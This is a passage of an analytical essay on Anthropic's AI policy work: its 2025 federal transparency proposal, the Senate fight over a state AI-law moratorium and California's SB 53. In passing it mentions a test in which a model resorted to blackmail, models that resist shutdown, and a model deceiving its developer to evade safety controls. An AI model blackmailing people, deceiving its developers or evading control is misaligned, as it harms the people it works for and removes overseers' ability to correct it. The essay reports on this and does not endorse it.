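One threshold in that policy requires stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had decided to apply those safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, and it did so with Opus 4. Under the July proposal, this decision would still have been Anthropic's alone. Its legal duty would have been to follow its own policy and to confirm before release that it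 had.

On release day, Anthropic would have published a system card describing the results of the weapons tests and the safeguards it had chosen. It could have withheld details that might help someone get around the safeguards.

It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report the blackmail test. The outline says a system card should summarise testing, results and required mitigations "under the SDF", meaning the company's safety framework. If that phrase applies to the testing as well as the mitigations, a company would only have to report the tests its framework includes. Anthropic published the blackmail result voluntarily, but another company might have had a legal argument for withholding a similar one.

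Suppose an employee then discovered that a filter Anthropic had certified was never switched on. If the company had known this, its certification would have been an illegal false statement, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty. The outline does not settle whether a company could escape the penalty for a deliberate lie by correcting it within thirty days.

Suppose the filter had worked but the tests had shown a much more dangerous model. If Anthropic's framework allowed the release, the company could have released the model, published the test results and still complied with the law. The proposal set no minimum level of safety, did not require outside testing, and gave the government no power to stop a release.

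The July 2025 outline also did not mention any duty to report accidents after release. However, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, Amodei later described Anthropic's transparency approach as having included the reporting of critical safety incidents.

The July proposal asked for less in one respect than Anthropic had wanted in October 2024, when it thought the law should also give developers a reason to adopt good practices. The only reason the proposal gave them was the prospect of public criticism.

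### The case for starting with disclosure

Anthropic's main argument for a light law was that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be counterproductive. The changelog in its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is some evidence of this. It lists five new versions between February and July 2026, and Congress could not have amended a statute that often.

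Amodei later wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Requiring disclosure first would produce evidence, which legislators could then use to address the risks that turned out to be real.

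The July proposal's omission of cyberattacks supports his point about foresight, but it also shows that a disclosure law can have the same problem. Under Anthropic's definition, a developer could have left cyberattacks out of its safety framework.

Companies were also disclosing so little that the public would have learned something from even a weak disclosure duty. In March 2025 Anthropic pointed out that no frontier developer was required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice". Three months later, a group of academics whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report cites an index on which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use.

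The political climate also favoured a modest proposal. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described transparency as a light-touch approach and the Trump administration as uninterested in strict rules. Amodei has since written that measures like this were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

### The case against disclosure alone

One objection is that a company can comply by publishing a weak policy and following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

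The absolute scores mean less than they seem to. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the grading criteria, and they concede that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They also graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that combined the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so most could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

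The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for Anthropic's proposal than the scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that such language makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The July proposal would have penalised companies for lying about whether they had kept them, but a company that promised only to test "as appropriate" could skip a particular test without clearly breaking its word. The penalty could therefore have encouraged lawyers to make safety frameworks vaguer.

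Some of Anthropic's minimum requirements would have helped. Most of the twelve companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the July proposal would have made each of them name someone responsible for its framework. It would also have prevented companies from withdrawing their frameworks, but not from weakening them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already become weaker without a clear justification. A company would have had to explain its procedure for making changes, but not the reasons for each one.

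The California report favoured transparency but warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can mislead the public even when good evidence exists. It cited the tobacco and oil industries as examples. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. The report concluded that independent parties should verify what AI companies disclose.

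Anthropic's proposal would have helped prevent a repeat of this by requiring companies to publish test results that outsiders could compare with their public statements. But each company would have chosen and run the tests and summarised the results itself. The ban on false statements covered only what a company said about its compliance with its own framework, so playing down a danger in a speech would not have broken this law.

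Anthropic's argument about outdated tests is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it does not answer this objection. An outside auditor could check whether a company had followed its own policy even if the government set no standard for what the policy should contain, and the audit would remain useful when the tests changed. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. Disclosure was a sensible place to start in 2025, but Anthropic could have asked for audits as well without giving up the flexibility it wanted. A year later, when it called for mandatory testing, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

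### Taking the proposal to Washington

Anthropic tried to fit its proposal into the administration's priorities, above all competition with China. Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then its head of policy, testified on June 25 before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His two main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right.

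The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23. Anthropic praised much of it the same day, including its plans to speed up data centre permits and its support for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models for national security risks. But Anthropic wanted the plan to do more on transparency, and called for a single national standard that would require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests. This request was firmer than the one in its March submission to the White House.

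In the reply, Anthropic also asked for "publicly-verifiable" standards, a request that went further than its July proposal. Under that proposal, the public could have read a company's certification but would have had little means of checking it. Anthropic cited the safeguards it had added to Opus 4 as evidence that safety need not slow innovation. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and a poorer company may find similar safeguards harder to afford.

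Anthropic agreed with the administration that overly prescriptive state laws could create a burdensome patchwork. But it said it would continue to oppose attempts to block state protections against powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act".

In mid-September Amodei and Clark went to Washington to press lawmakers and officials for national transparency rules, export controls and a federal policy on jobs lost to automation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025). Amodei criticised unnamed officials for treating the contest with China like "two companies fighting for a market", which he thought left out the larger questions of safety. A week earlier Anthropic (2025) had also backed state disclosure rules by endorsing California's SB 53, writing that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

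## How the Senate removed the moratorium, and how much Anthropic mattered

On June 5, Amodei published his essay attacking the House version of the moratorium, and Senate Republicans replaced that version the same day. The House version would have barred states from enforcing AI laws. The new draft, from Cruz's committee, would instead deny federal broadband money to states that enforced them, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

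Cruz made the change to get past the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills. A plain ban on enforcing state laws doesn't spend or raise federal money. But a promise not to enforce them can stay in the bill if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, as Arnold and Bullock explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025). Outside a reconciliation bill, the moratorium would have needed 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 senators.

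### What states stood to lose

The money came from BEAD, a federal programme that expands internet access in poorly served areas. The Commerce Department had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, though they had not yet spent any of it. Cruz's bill added $500 million for states that agreed to stop enforcing their AI laws. He said a state could lose only this new money.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, read the draft differently. In *The AI Moratorium*, they pointed to a separate clause that let the department take back any BEAD grant from a state that was breaking the moratorium. A state that accepted a little of the new money and then enforced an AI law, even by accident, could therefore lose its share of the old money too. Even a state that refused the new money would have to accept the moratorium to get its old grant back if the department withdrew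 it for another reason, such as wasteful spending.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, thought the threat was more immediate. She argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that no state could pass its old money on to broadband companies until it certified that it was complying.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advises on whether a provision satisfies the Byrd Rule. She approved Cruz's draft on June 21, which surprised many people in Washington. Obsolete reports that Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance had both expected the moratorium to drop out of the bill. But on June 25 she met Cruz and Cantwell and, by Cantwell's account, asked for a rewrite (The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*). A source told Axios the problem was that the draft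 didn't make clear which funds the condition covered. She approved the moratorium again on June 27.

The new wording settled part of the dispute. LawAI's follow-up commentary, *The AI moratorium*, concluded that a state could now lose its old money for breaking the moratorium only if it took some of the new $500 million.

Utah, for example, had been promised $317 million and had a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. Under the final wording, Utah could refuse the new money and keep enforcing that law. If the department divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the old money, Utah's share would be about $3.7 million. Accepting it would put the whole $317 million at risk.

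Few well-advised states would have wanted that bargain. Cantwell replied that they might not get a choice, because the Commerce Secretary had to approve each state's broadband plan and could reject any plan that left out the new money. Cruz's office said she was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

If Cruz was right, the rewrite removed much of the danger to the laws Anthropic cared about. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and California was the other state most likely to regulate frontier developers. LawAI expected that wealthy states like these could decline the money and keep regulating. Obsolete calculated that BEAD grants were worth 0.3 percent of New York's state budget but 22 percent of Montana's. The pressure would have fallen mainly on poorer, rural states, many of which had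 Republican senators.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican opponent in the Senate. She wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that bans using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. Under their agreement, states could also keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

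That last condition probably defeated the purpose of the exemption. A law against AI voice cloning burdens AI and little else, so the Institute for Law & AI thought the ELVIS Act would most likely fail the test. The next day, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, published this analysis among more than twenty objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, considered the compromise worse than the ten-year version in one respect, because it applied the same test to common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for wrongs such as negligence.

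On the morning of June 30, Republicans still seemed to have the votes. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, describes how the deal collapsed over the rest of the day. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and urged listeners to call their senators. Davis says that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon phoned Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she abandoned the compromise. At about eight that evening, she announced that its language was unacceptable. An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

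Supporters hoped that Trump would rescue the moratorium. Cruz said the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement during the night. Davis says he had urged the White House not to intervene.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The Senate voted on the moratorium after four in the morning on July 1, during an all-night session on amendments to the budget bill. Ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to remove it.

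The contest had been much closer a few hours earlier. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were expected to vote for removal, so opponents of the moratorium needed four Republicans to reach 51. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the count to 50, but a tie would have kept the moratorium in the bill. Then Susan Collins of Maine signed on to Blackburn's amendment. Cruz was still telling reporters that "The night is young," but by Nguyen's account, Collins's support probably decided the outcome.

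Once he had lost, Cruz proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded individual votes. Axios reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Neil Chilson, the moratorium supporter from the Abundance Institute, later said that the near-unanimous result was a way to save face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed this account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) and saw no reason to doubt it. Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look smaller, but Cruz's proposal for a voice vote fits Chilson's explanation.

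Between 51 and 99 senators therefore actually opposed the moratorium, and probably more than 51, because Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rick Scott of Florida had also criticised it. But Nguyen goes too far in treating all 52 Republican votes for removal as proof of the populists' power. Many of those senators had been ready to pass the compromise the day before, and they had nothing to gain by going on record for a provision that had already lost.

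Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, but even that is poor evidence that he supported it. He opposed the whole budget bill, and Mowshowitz writes that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

The Senate then passed the bill without the moratorium by 51 votes to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the original clause, promised to keep working for preemption (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*).

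### The opponents and their reasons

Many of the most important opponents were Republican state officials. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general of both parties (Blackburn counts 37) and more than 260 state legislators, according to MeriTalk. These officials stood to lose power over their own laws, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss them as enemies of business or of Trump.

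Outside government, the advocacy group Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society organisations against the moratorium. Unions, songwriters and child-safety groups also opposed it, as did the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. Parents whose children had died after harm online also wrote to Congress. They included Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

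Cruz had added the BEAD condition to satisfy the Byrd Rule, but Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that it backfired, because opposition groups could now also warn senators that their states might lose broadband money.

Blackburn explained her vote in terms of "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025) lists the federal laws she wanted before Congress overrode the states: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, and a privacy law. Hawley told reporters, "I want to regulate." Scott wanted states to keep innovating, and Johnson thought a ten-year freeze "might be a little long", according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Nguyen describes Paul as a longstanding critic of Big Tech and calls Collins's decision a shock, but doesn't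 give Collins's reasons.

None of these senators is on record citing biological weapons, models that resist shutdown or the other dangers in Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz, who worries about those dangers, observed that opponents hardly mentioned them. He presumed such fears had a large influence in the background but offered no evidence.

The objection closest to Amodei's came from Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, but she posted it on June 3, two days before he published his. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands was dangerous. She had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and she threatened to vote against it if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. The threat was serious because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

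### Who credited Anthropic

No senator or Senate aide appears to have publicly credited Anthropic with the result. In her article, Blackburn thanks governors and attorneys general. In her statement after the vote, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell praises state officials and advocacy groups of the left and right but names no AI company. She and Markey do not mention Anthropic in their published list of objections to the five-year compromise either. Opponents on the committee had quoted Amodei's essay earlier in June, but as only one of ten reasons to oppose the moratorium.

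Most reporters credited conservatives. The Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes a long campaign by Republican officials, think tanks and activists, and adds only that "some tech companies" also opposed the moratorium. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal on the last day was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk that had lobbied against the moratorium, broadly agreed.

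Bannon and Davis had reason to exaggerate their part, and Blackburn's office denies that Bannon changed her mind. Blackburn may have left the deal because lawyers and musicians told her that it would not protect the ELVIS Act. Neither explanation involves Anthropic. Bannon even named Amodei, along with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and White House AI adviser David Sacks, as people who he said should not be left to direct AI development without regulation.

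The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gave Anthropic some credit. It called the removal of the moratorium a major victory for those who shared Anthropic's fears about AI, and said the company's "legislative victories" were probably due in part to its lobbyists. This is the newspaper's inference, since the article named no senator whom the lobbyists had persuaded and quoted nobody who thought they had made the difference.

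### Votes, a divided industry and an alternative

Anthropic may have changed votes without receiving public credit. Its lobbyists worked in private, and a Republican who was denouncing Big Tech had little reason to thank an AI company, especially one that had annoyed the White House. With the count at 50 to 50, persuading a single senator could have decided the outcome.

Still, the Republicans who mattered most had other reasons for their votes. Blackburn had worked on the NO FAKES Act in the previous Congress and was defending a law her own state had passed. Hawley and Paul were already known critics of the technology industry. Albergotti had predicted in May that Anthropic's lobbying in Congress would probably make little difference, and nothing on the public record contradicts him.

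The Institute for Law & AI's influence is much easier to trace than Anthropic's. Its lawyers wrote that the moratorium could threaten all BEAD funding, and the parliamentarian reopened her review over that question the same week. She may have noticed the risk independently or heard about it from Cantwell. But Cantwell and Markey quoted the institute's analysis of the ELVIS Act on the day the compromise collapsed, and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, used its reading of the broadband clause to question what supporters were telling senators. There is no comparable evidence connecting Anthropic's arguments to the Republicans who decided the vote.

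Anthropic probably had more effect on how united the industry looked. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon backed the moratorium, and Altman had told Cruz at a hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Because of Amodei's essay, supporters could not truthfully claim that every leading AI developer agreed. A senator who worried about holding back American AI could also point out that the head of one of them opposed the moratorium.

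It is doubtful that this helped much. The Republicans who broke with Cruz disliked the moratorium partly because they saw it as a favour to technology companies, so a united industry might have hardened their opposition. The senators more likely to care what AI companies thought mostly stayed with Cruz until he had lost. Anthropic's own trade group, TechNet, also made the company's dissent less clear. It responded warmly to the five-year compromise, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

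Amodei also proposed a federal transparency standard in place of the moratorium. Like him, Blackburn wanted Congress to pass a federal law before preempting state laws, but she wanted laws on children, artists and privacy. She could also have found the argument in many other places, including Obernolte's remark in February about preempting "something with nothing".

Blackburn's amendment only deleted a section of the bill, so senators could vote for it without a replacement policy. Few people seem to have noticed that Amodei had proposed one, a transparency standard. After the vote, Mowshowitz complained that nobody had proposed a plan for governing AI in the long term. This was unfair to Amodei, who had outlined at least the start of one, but Mowshowitz had followed the fight closely, and his complaint suggests that the standard played little part in it. Anthropic published the detailed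 version of the standard only after Trump had signed the bill.

The moratorium would probably have failed without Anthropic's opposition. Blackburn's break with Cruz, the objections of Republican state officials and the threat to broadband money explain the result well enough, and Anthropic is not known to have contributed to any of them.

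## Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53

In 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on frontier AI. He shaped it around the report that Governor Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, while repeating that it would have preferred a federal law.

The endorsement followed from the policy Anthropic had set out in October 2024, when it described state regulation as a backstop in case Congress moved too slowly. California was a better backstop than most states because a law there could reach nearly all the companies that a federal law would have covered. Amodei (2025) noted in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

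Anthropic also repeated Amodei's argument from June that a legal duty to publish would stop companies from cutting back their voluntary disclosures in order to compete.

### What the law requires

The law applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

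Those duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 covers some cyberattacks, which Anthropic's July proposal did not mention, but it leaves out attacks in which a person closely directs the model. The July draft of the bill had included models that merely assist in a cyberattack.

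Every large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the document every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework can still comply. In other respects the law is stricter than Anthropic's July proposal. That proposal would have penalised a company for lying about whether it followed its framework, while SB 53 also penalises it for not following the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who knowingly played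 down a catastrophic risk in a speech could break this law.

A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third parties were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

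Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and a dangerous model could do harm at that stage. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only once the theft had led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count as an incident before anyone is hurt, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke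 deception, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the blackmail test in Amodei's essay.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the San Francisco Public Press objected that late amendments had excluded most people who work for AI companies. That criticism is largely right, though other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the law's disclosure rules, so the newspaper was wrong to suggest that employees can safely report only critical safety incidents.

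A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or honesty, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can sue to recover. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, though the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025, so one maximum fine would have equaled about 75 minutes of its revenue. The act sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect their reporting duties.

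Violations of the bill may be harder to detect than to punish. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual independent audits to the bill, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that catching a company that broke its promises would now depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. Anthropic still praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice.

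### Why Amodei preferred it to SB 1047

Amodei told KQED (2025), San Francisco's public broadcaster, that Anthropic had seen "a good idea at the heart" of SB 1047 but had mixed feelings about the bill. He had worried that "having to comply with all these precise tests would be too rigid", because the tests would soon be out of date. SB 53 instead requires companies to disclose the tests they choose. Amodei also liked its distinction between large and small companies, because he did not want to hold back competitors or be accused of doing so.

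Amodei's account of SB 1047 makes the bill sound more like a list of tests than it was. According to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable precautions. The rigidity he feared would have come mainly from the new state board that was to issue guidance and set auditing standards.

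The two bills also differed in how much they could cost a developer. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. SB 53 bans no model, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, confirms that it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Anthropic had good reasons to prefer a flexible law, but SB 53 also threatened its business much less than SB 1047 did.

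Amodei thought SB 53 could have gone further, and Anthropic's endorsement asked for three improvements:

- The threshold of 10^26 operations was an acceptable start, but it might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Legislators had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on the last two points, simplifying the disclosures and removing the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Under the final text, California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

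### Which companies the law covers

Three imaginary companies illustrate how SB 53 differs from Anthropic's July proposal, which gave example thresholds of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. One is a start-up that has trained only small models. The other two have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations that would meet Anthropic's other criteria.

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal |
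|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mid-sized lab with $200 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no safety framework | Fully covered |
| Largest lab, with $10 billion in revenue | Fully covered | Fully covered |

The mid-sized lab could build a model as dangerous as the largest lab's without having to tell anyone how it manages the danger. The gap is even wider for a company that sells nothing. If such a company spent $1.5 billion a year on research and used its models only internally, Anthropic's proposal would have required it to publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, it would not have to publish a framework or a transparency report, however powerful its models were. It also would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal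 use, because that requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect startups and "in fact proposed an early version of it". The dates are consistent with this. Anthropic published its example revenue threshold of $100 million on July 7. The July 8 version of SB 53 had only a computing threshold, and on July 16 the Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups.

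Neither the committee's July analysis nor Wiener credited Anthropic. Wiener told legislators that he had worked out the amendment with the committee, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. Anthropic may have suggested the figure privately, the committee may have taken it from the published proposal, or the two may have arrived at the same round number separately.

The increase to $500 million came later. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) shows that it was already in the bill's September 2 text, and the Assembly committee listed it among changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Amodei's claim is fair if he meant the idea of exempting companies by revenue. But Anthropic's version would have exempted fewer companies than the final law, and Anthropic's alternative test based on spending was never added to the bill.

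Amodei also exaggerated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic reports, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic later moved towards California's figure. Its June 2026 proposal for a federal law (Anthropic (2026)) would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, but it kept the $1 billion spending test and lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations.

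### What the endorsement could still change

By September 8, Anthropic could do little to change the wording. Wiener had made his last amendments on September 5, and the legislature was due to finish its work on September 12. The provisions Anthropic wanted to improve became law unchanged.

Anthropic could still influence legislators and the governor. The amendments sent the bill back to the Assembly committee on September 11, where it passed 12 to 1. The state Senate gave final approval on September 13, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Neither vote was close, so it isn't obvious that one company's support decided either of them.

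Newsom's signature was less certain, since he had vetoed SB 1047 after much of the industry opposed it. KQED wrote that Anthropic's support might help persuade him. But his administration had helped negotiate the amendments, so he was unlikely to find the bill wholly unacceptable. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, had told Transformer before the endorsement that he was about 75 percent confident the bill would become law by the end of September.

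The endorsement probably helped most by making it easier for Newsom to sign the bill. As in the fight over the moratorium, opponents could not claim to speak for every frontier developer. This may have mattered to a governor who wanted to regulate AI without appearing hostile to California's technology industry, but no evidence shows that he would have vetoed the bill without the endorsement.

### The trade groups and the other labs

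The bill's registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Anthropic's trade group, TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. At the September 11 hearing, Anthropic's lobbyist spoke for the bill, and TechNet's representative spoke against it a few minutes later, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

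In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that SB 53 regulated developers by size instead of by the risk of their models. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. This was a strong point, and the governor's advisers had warned against thresholds based on company size. But removing the threshold would have extended the full set of duties to more small developers, the companies that critics of state AI laws usually say they want to protect.

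In the letter, the groups also complained of a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. That is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. They had a better case when they asked for time to correct mistakes. They wanted at least 60 days, and Anthropic's July proposal would have given companies 30, but SB 53 allows none.

KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, and it was apparently the only one to do so before the legislature passed it. The committee's list of registered supporters includes no other frontier developer. At the hearing, committee vice chair Diane Dixon asked why the "large platforms" had not taken a position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

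In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom asking him to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice on AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, as AI News pointed out, but its proposal would have let companies avoid much of the law.

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, however, later reported that other developers had supported Wiener's effort, citing a statement in which Meta called the law a positive step. OpenAI also welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, but Tech Policy Press reports that neither company had openly championed the bill.

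### One state and national policy

Opponents also argued that California should not set AI policy for the whole country. Andreessen Horowitz had pressed its Commerce Clause objection to state AI bills shortly before the endorsement. AI companies usually offer the same model in every state, so a California law can affect users and competitors in other states, whose representatives never voted on it.

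Wiener told the committee that California could "really drive this conversation nationally" and that passing the bill would send a loud signal around the country. Both he and Anthropic would have preferred a federal rule, but Clark wrote on X that without one, SB 53 was "a solid blueprint".

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still replace it with federal rules. The law also blocks California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

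The objection is weaker against a disclosure law than against a rule about how to build a model. A company that publishes its safety framework for California has published it for everyone, and this does no harm to people in other states. Compliance gets harder if other states require different documents or set different deadlines. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A company could comply with both laws by meeting the shorter deadline, which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop it from building a frontier model.

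### The signing and what followed

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that it would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was pleased California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The law provides much less harmonization than OpenAI had asked for in August. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. Companies would still have to make their other disclosures to California.

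On December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

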